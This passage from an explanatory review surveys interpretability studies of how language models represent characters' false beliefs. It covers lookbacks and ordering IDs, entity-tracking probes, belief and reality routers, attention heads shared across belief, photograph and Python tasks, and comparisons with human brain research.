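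The mechanism is less clear when stories have more characters. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three of these models did well when no character could see another, but none consistently solved the versions with visibility sentences. Further swaps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported the binding and answer lookbacks for three characters, which makes a simple bias between two options a less likely explanation for those two lookbacks. There is no such evidence from three-character stories for the visibility lookback.

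The researchers also ran some of the experiments on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. In one swap, they used the story about Noor, where the correct answer was "almond milk", the second of the story's two possible states. They replaced activations from that prompt with activations from an unrelated story, where the correct answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two states. Between layers 33 and 51, the swap made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. The swaps for visibility also left a gap, this time between layers 17 and 26.

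This result is striking because the two stories share only the order of their states. But Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary, since they could not repeat every experiment there. They also found that the pointer occupied very different directions in BigToM and CausalToM. The model seems to process both sets of stories in a similar way but store the information differently, so a tool that reads the pointer in one set might fail on the other.

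*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that the model can use a character's belief without a lookback when the prompt simply states that belief.

Ordering IDs also become less reliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with prompts that list who loves what and then ask about one person. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. The researchers replaced the last token's activations with those from another prompt, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model's new answer shows what the activations refer to:

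| New answer | What the activations refer to |
|---|---|
| jam | The second person in the list |
| ale | Ann, whatever her position |
| pie | The word "pie" itself |

With 20 people in the list, position determined Gemma 2 2B's answers near the beginning and the end, but explained only about 20% of them in the middle, where the model relied more on the name in the question or on a direct reference to the answer. When position did influence an answer there, the model often chose an item next to the right one. The model might therefore use a different mix of mechanisms for a story about a crowded party than for one about Bob and Carla, and make different mistakes.

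### Assembling an answer or keeping a record

In CausalToM, each container gets one drink and nothing changes after that, whereas in most false-belief stories something moves. A model could handle this by keeping a full record of where everything is and updating it after each event. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record.

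Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then list changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence like "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". For objects mentioned in the prompt, probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in that sentence reached almost 90% accuracy in CodeLlama 13B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that predicted which of the seven boxes held an object, if any, stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The contrast was similar in Llama 3.1 70B.

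Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once they know which box the sentence is about. Probes at the sentences describing changes showed little sign that the models update each box's contents as they read. A box's earlier contents were also not easiest to read in earlier layers, as they should have been if the models worked through the changes one by one in successive layers after reaching the question.

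The probes could miss a record that a model stores non-linearly or spreads over many tokens. The 90% figure also overstates how well they worked, because most objects are not in the box. When the probes predicted that an object was there, they were right only 57% of the time. CodeLlama 13B rarely completed the whole list correctly after several changes, so it may not be surprising that it lacked a full record. Llama 3.1 70B did better, but it also often failed without worked examples.

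The results don't necessarily conflict with the 2021 experiment in which probes could recover the current contents of beakers from T5. T5's encoder processes a text in both directions, so its activations for the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to the beaker later. Llama models process text only from left to right, so their activations for "the jar is in Box 2" can't change when a later sentence removes the jar.

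Instead, the models seem to mark the jar as removed at the sentence describing the removal. Erasing this mark from the activations at the word "jar" could bring the jar back into the answer. Erasing it at the box's number had no such effect. This suggests that the mark means "the jar is gone" and not "the jar is gone from Box 2". If so, the models should wrongly leave out an object whenever the prompt removes it, or something with the same name, from a different box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases and measured how often this happened:

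| What happens in the prompt | Box in question | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the one in Box 0 is taken out | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| A peach is taken out of Box 1 and then put into Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two cases, erasing the mark corrected between 59% and 74% of the mistakes. It helped less in the peach case, where the model also has to track the order of the two events.

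A shortcut like this would be a serious problem in a false-belief story. If Mary takes the book out of the box while John is away, the book is gone, but John still thinks it is there. A mark that indicates only that the book is gone can't represent both the book's absence and John's belief. The box prompts contain no characters, though, so they don't show whether models use the same shortcut for beliefs.

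The evidence suggests that the model labels the words of the story as it reads, and works out a particular character's view of a particular object when it needs an answer. The word "track" can suggest that it instead keeps a running account of what John knows. The model's method can still count as tracking, in the sense that John's words and actions depend on what he could have seen. But a researcher who probes the model at the sentence where John leaves the room might find no sign of his belief, even if the model later answers correctly.

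It also means that the model must combine many labels at once when a story is long. In the box task, the link between a removed object and its box became harder to read as the number of changes grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because the model then tracks fewer changes at a time. This may partly explain why the best models in Ackerman's game got nearly everything right when they could reason in writing first.

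## Is the machinery specific to beliefs, or general?

Models seem to solve the box task, which has no characters, in much the same way as they handle stories about beliefs. To work out where John thinks his book is, a model might therefore use machinery that it also uses for objects, pictures or computer programs. Two studies from 2026 looked for such machinery, one by contrasting what a character believes with what is true, and the other by contrasting out-of-date records with current ones.

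### Beliefs that a text states and beliefs that it implies

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, compares two ways of giving a character a belief. A prompt can state the belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or leave the reader to infer it. In one prompt of the second kind, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The prompt ends "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is "blue".

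The painters act in random order, so Carol is mistaken if Ben paints last and right if Anna does. A model that always repeats the last colour gets half the answers right.

The researchers then changed which painter Carol saw. For stated beliefs, they changed or added a clause about who saw whom, which should make no difference:

| Model | Inferred belief changes | Stated belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
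| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 95% |

Describing an observation has very large effects here, but the prompt always names the painter Carol saw. A model could look up that name and return the colour from the sentence about that painter, without working out anything about Carol. Random order rules out a preference for the last colour, but not this shortcut.

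A smaller test gave GPT-4o-mini both kinds of evidence in one prompt, which stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then had someone repaint the object. The model switched to the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when the character missed it. The model was therefore not just repeating the stated belief or the most recent colour.

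Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, models became reliable at inferring a character's beliefs from what the character saw. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but scored 28 percentage points higher when the painter the character saw acted last. Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the last colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three 7B models did well in either order, although only the Qwen family was tested on both sides of the boundary.

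Part of this boundary is due to prompting. With four worked examples, a 3B model reached 87% regardless of order. The same examples did not teach it to keep a character's belief separate from a conflicting fact, which may be the more important limit.

### A shared value and a separate selector

To find out how larger models keep belief and fact apart, Steele and colleagues put both in one prompt, which says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is actually red. The prompt ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Base models also needed worked examples to complete both versions reliably.

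The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions that controls which colour the model gives. They call the part of the activation along these directions the value slot. Directions found with stated beliefs also changed answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa. In base models, the effect on the other kind of belief was 74% to 97% as large as the effect on the kind used to find the directions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 47% as large one way and 89% the other way.

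The value slot does not distinguish belief from reality. Swapping it can turn "blue" into "red" in the same way for what Anna thinks and for what is true. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much effect on answers about the real colour as on answers about her belief, compared with about 3% for random directions.

At the last token of the prompt, the model chooses between the real colour and the one a character believes. For example, it normally completes "The cup is" with "red", the real colour. The researchers took a few directions of the last token's activation from another prompt, in which a character believes that a different object is green. When they put these into the prompt about the cup, the model answered "blue", the colour a character believes the cup to be.

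The swap made the model give Anna's belief about the cup. If it had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". A matching swap made the model answer a belief question with the real colour. Both worked every time in the main tests on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2, and neither brought in the other prompt's colour. Steele and colleagues call the part responsible a router. Like the ID in the lookback experiment that turned "coffee" into "beer", it selects a value without containing one.

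Belief and reality have separate routers. In the main tests, substituting one for the other produced at most 16% of the normal effect.

A successful swap shows what a set of directions can do, but the model may not rely on those directions when it runs normally. The researchers therefore removed each router from the activations without putting anything in its place:

| Model | Question | Correct before | Correct after |
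|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | What does Anna think? | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | What is true? | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What does Anna think? | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What is true? | 77% | 2% |

The answers moved towards the competing colour. Removing the other question's router, or random directions, had little effect. This is much better evidence that the model uses the routers than the swaps alone, and it answers much of the objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a flexible search can make almost any swap succeed.

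In one control, inserting the belief router into a question that already asks about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the inserted activations were slightly unnatural.

The experiments also use very simple prompts, with a few colours and short names, in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B passed the accuracy checks on only one of five prompt samples, while the 14B version passed on all five. In the main router tests, only one character has a belief, so the results don't show whether the model selects Anna's belief in particular or just selects a belief instead of the truth.

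### A label that the value slot does not use

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to classify whether each colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe classified every colour correctly in layers 1 to 28.

The value slot controls answers about belief and reality in the same way, and the model chooses between them at the question. The probe result alone could wrongly suggest that the model separates the two at the colour words. The words "believes" and "in reality" come before the colours, so the probe may simply detect which of them the model has just read.

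To answer about Anna, the model has to find the right one of two colours, and the label could still help it do so, as the address does in a lookback. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer, but they did not test whether attention heads match it with anything at the colour words.

### Photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues asked more directly whether models use special machinery for beliefs. They varied two things in their story about the food truck: whether Alice's belief was out of date, and which street was the right answer. This gave three kinds of prompt pair:

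| What changes | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice is out of date | The truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it. Answer: Elm | The truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice sees it. Answer: Elm |
| The answer | The truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it. Answer: Elm | The truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice misses it. Answer: Juniper |
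| Both | The truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it. Answer: Elm | The truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice sees it. Answer: Juniper |

The researchers took each attention head's output at the last token of one prompt and put it into the other. The head's score is how far this moved the log-odds towards the answer the swap should produce.

In the first row, the correct answer to both prompts is "Elm". If a head carries the signal that Alice's belief is out of date, moving its output from the first prompt to the second should make the model favour "Juniper", the truck's old location in that prompt. A head that carried only the word "Elm" could not produce this shift.

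Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 attention heads. The heads that responded to whether Alice's information was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups.

When both things changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores for the two separate changes. The sums had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual scores, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the separate scores alone. Most heads have little effect, so this correlation mainly describes a small number of important ones. But randomly reassigning scores among heads in the same layer never produced a correlation above about 0.45, so the match depends on the individual heads. In Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation was 0.99.

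The researchers then tested two versions of the task that don't involve anyone's beliefs, one about a photograph and one in Python. In the photograph version, the question is where the truck appears in a picture taken before or after it was moved. In the Python version, the task is to give an item in b, which is either a copy of list a or another name for the same list, in which case any change to a also appears in b.

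The same heads mattered in all three tasks. These are the correlations between their scores:

| Tasks compared | Heads that respond to being out of date | Heads that respond to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A memorised plot about people leaving rooms would not explain why the same heads matter for Python. Sahin and colleagues accept that a more abstract template could still explain it, because all their prompts have a similar structure in which something makes a record, the world changes, and the model is asked about the record.

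The stories also have a confound, because the out-of-date answer is always the first location mentioned. These heads could simply be choosing between the first location and the second. The researchers used Python programs to separate the two possibilities. When they held the position of the correct answer fixed, the heads they had selected on belief stories kept roughly 90% or more of their effect.

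More surprisingly, in a further Python test, the heads' outputs depended on whether a list was a copy, but hardly on whether the item in question had changed. If the same is true of characters, the signal might mean that John has missed something, rather than that he is wrong about the book. That would fit the mistakes that several models made about absent teammates in Ackerman's game. The item's position also affected the heads' outputs, so the result is only suggestive.

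### How well the signal transfers

Similar scores don't prove that the heads use the same signal in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 heads that respond to out-of-date beliefs. They found the direction separating out-of-date from current records in one task, then added it to the heads' outputs in another. Here is how far each direction moved the log-odds towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction:

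| Task being steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The direction from photographs changed answers about Alice slightly more than the direction from belief stories did. These heads therefore don't need a belief-specific signal to change what the model says about her. But the direction from Python had less than a quarter of the normal effect on photographs, so the tasks share only part of the signal, or use it differently. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on beliefs, which may partly explain why transfer to beliefs worked best. They also tested each task's own direction on the same prompts they had used to find it, which favours that direction.

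The edits that redirected later heads' attention between the two locations affected the final answers unevenly. Subtracting the signal from false-belief prompts lowered accuracy only slightly, from 96.9% to 94.2%. Adding it to true-belief prompts lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while control directions left accuracy between 78% and 98%. These edits were four times as large as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

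The altered queries alone reproduced just under a third of the shift in log-odds, so the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

The study tests two instruction-tuned models on three story templates and one Python template, and applies steering only to Qwen. Each story has one relevant change, and no character revises a belief more than once.

### Are the two studies describing the same thing?

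In both accounts, the model separates the choice of a value from the value itself. Both also resemble a lookback. But the experiments vary different things:

| | Steele and colleagues | Sahin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A character's belief against reality | An out-of-date record against a current one |
| What determines the right value | The question | What happened in the story |
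| What the researchers changed | Directions in the residual stream | Outputs of attention heads, and the residual stream |

Steele and colleagues' belief router could be a general signal to choose the value that isn't true. Their router prompts can't rule this out, because the character's belief always differs from reality. A question about Alice's belief when she has seen the truck move would separate the two possibilities. A belief router should still be active, because the question is about her belief, but a signal to choose the untrue value should be absent, because her belief is up to date.

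The two accounts could also describe successive steps. The model might first use the question to determine whose view is relevant, then use the story to determine whether that view includes the latest change. Nobody has tested both steps in the same model on the same prompts.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, bring the accounts closer by looking beyond beliefs. A cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief, yesterday, or if things were different. The researchers found directions that switched the answer in one of these contexts and used them unchanged in the others. They scored the result as

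transfer = (effect in other contexts − effect of random directions) / (effect in its own context − effect of random directions).

A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means as good as in the original context. The average was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The Qwen and Falcon3 averages were only just above that, and each model had at least one run below it. Directions found with paintings transferred less well than the others.

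In all three models, transfer between beliefs and hypothetical or possible situations was slightly better than transfer between different kinds of context usually was, so beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts. This fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that photographs and beliefs share machinery.

The link has a large gap, however, because the transfer test used beliefs that the prompt states outright, and the same three small models could not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. The test shows that the models process "Alice believes the flower is green" much like "yesterday the flower was green", but not that they handle what Alice missed in the same way. Tests on Qwen2.5-14B did include inferred beliefs, and found that they share a value slot with values inferred about paintings, but those tests did not cover the router.

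How general a router looks can also depend on the comparison used to find it. Directions that distinguish what Alice believes now from what she used to believe did not transfer to each other at all in the larger models. The search finds whatever separates the two cases it is given, so when one case is always reality, it may find a broad difference between what is real and what is not.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* also suggests why a model might report a belief correctly and then fail to act on it. In one test, a rule sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions that changed Qwen2.5-3B's answer about an object's colour never changed its answer about who would get the object, which a different set of directions controlled. If beliefs work the same way, changing a model's answer about what John believes might not change how the model has him behave.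 But this test had one rule and no beliefs, and in Falcon3 the colour directions also changed the recipient about half the time.

### The comparison with the human brain

Sahin and colleagues took the photograph task from research on people, where it has mostly supported the opposite conclusion. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories with the same content about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects what a person believes, but not whether the belief is true. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that people have a specialised system for thinking about minds. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found show almost the reverse pattern, reflecting whether a record is out of date but not what it contains.

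The human evidence is disputed, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, found that photograph stories are particularly difficult and tax working memory heavily. Activity in this region falls as memory load rises, so the difference in activity between the tasks may not come from thinking about minds. Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave matched versions of both tasks to 11 people with brain damage, and each person either did well on both or had trouble with both.

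Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied a method from neuroscience to 11 language models. They ranked units, or individual numbers in the activations, by how much more strongly they responded to false beliefs than to false photographs. Switching off the top 1% did no more damage to performance on belief tasks than switching off random units. Switching off units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic did more damage to belief tasks than switching off the supposed belief units.

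That search used only ten stories of each kind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated 100 stories for each condition, covered more kinds of social reasoning and tested 20 models. Switching off the selected units impaired social reasoning slightly more than switching off the least responsive ones. It had a similar effect on keeping track of objects, so these units were not specific to minds either. Both methods could miss belief-specific machinery spread thinly over many units, and a small specialised part could exist alongside the general machinery.

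### Does general machinery count?

One view is that if a model treats Alice as it treats a photograph, it does not represent her knowledge at all. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue correctly shows where the truck was, but Alice is mistaken about where it is now. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* makes this point about a similar story, in which Julia and the reader disagree about the current location of an ice cream van. Alice will also drive to the wrong street and be surprised, and someone could correct her by phone. A model couldn't predict any of this just from a signal that a record is old.

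Some false beliefs were never true. Because of the label, Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, but it never did. If Mary lies to Ann about the book, Ann's belief was never true either. All the belief stories in Sahin and colleagues' study involve a belief that was once correct, so the heads they found might play no part in these cases.

The opposing view is that general parts can do a specific job. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, points out that no specialised mechanism could pass a false-belief task alone. People need memory, language and perception to follow the story, and the dispute is over whether they need anything more. A model that uses one process for Alice's belief, a photograph and a Python list may have learned that all three can keep an old value after the world has changed. That is more useful than a template for stories about people who leave rooms,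 because it can apply to unfamiliar plots.

The second view is more convincing if tracking means that a character's words and actions depend on what the character could have perceived. That definition allows for general machinery, as long as the model connects a general signal to the right person and the right fact. Otherwise, in a story where John missed the move and Ann saw it, a signal that somebody's information is out of date would cause mistakes like those in the box task. The ordering IDs in CausalToM connect each drink to a character, which is the best evidence so far that a model can use general machinery to represent what a particular person knows.
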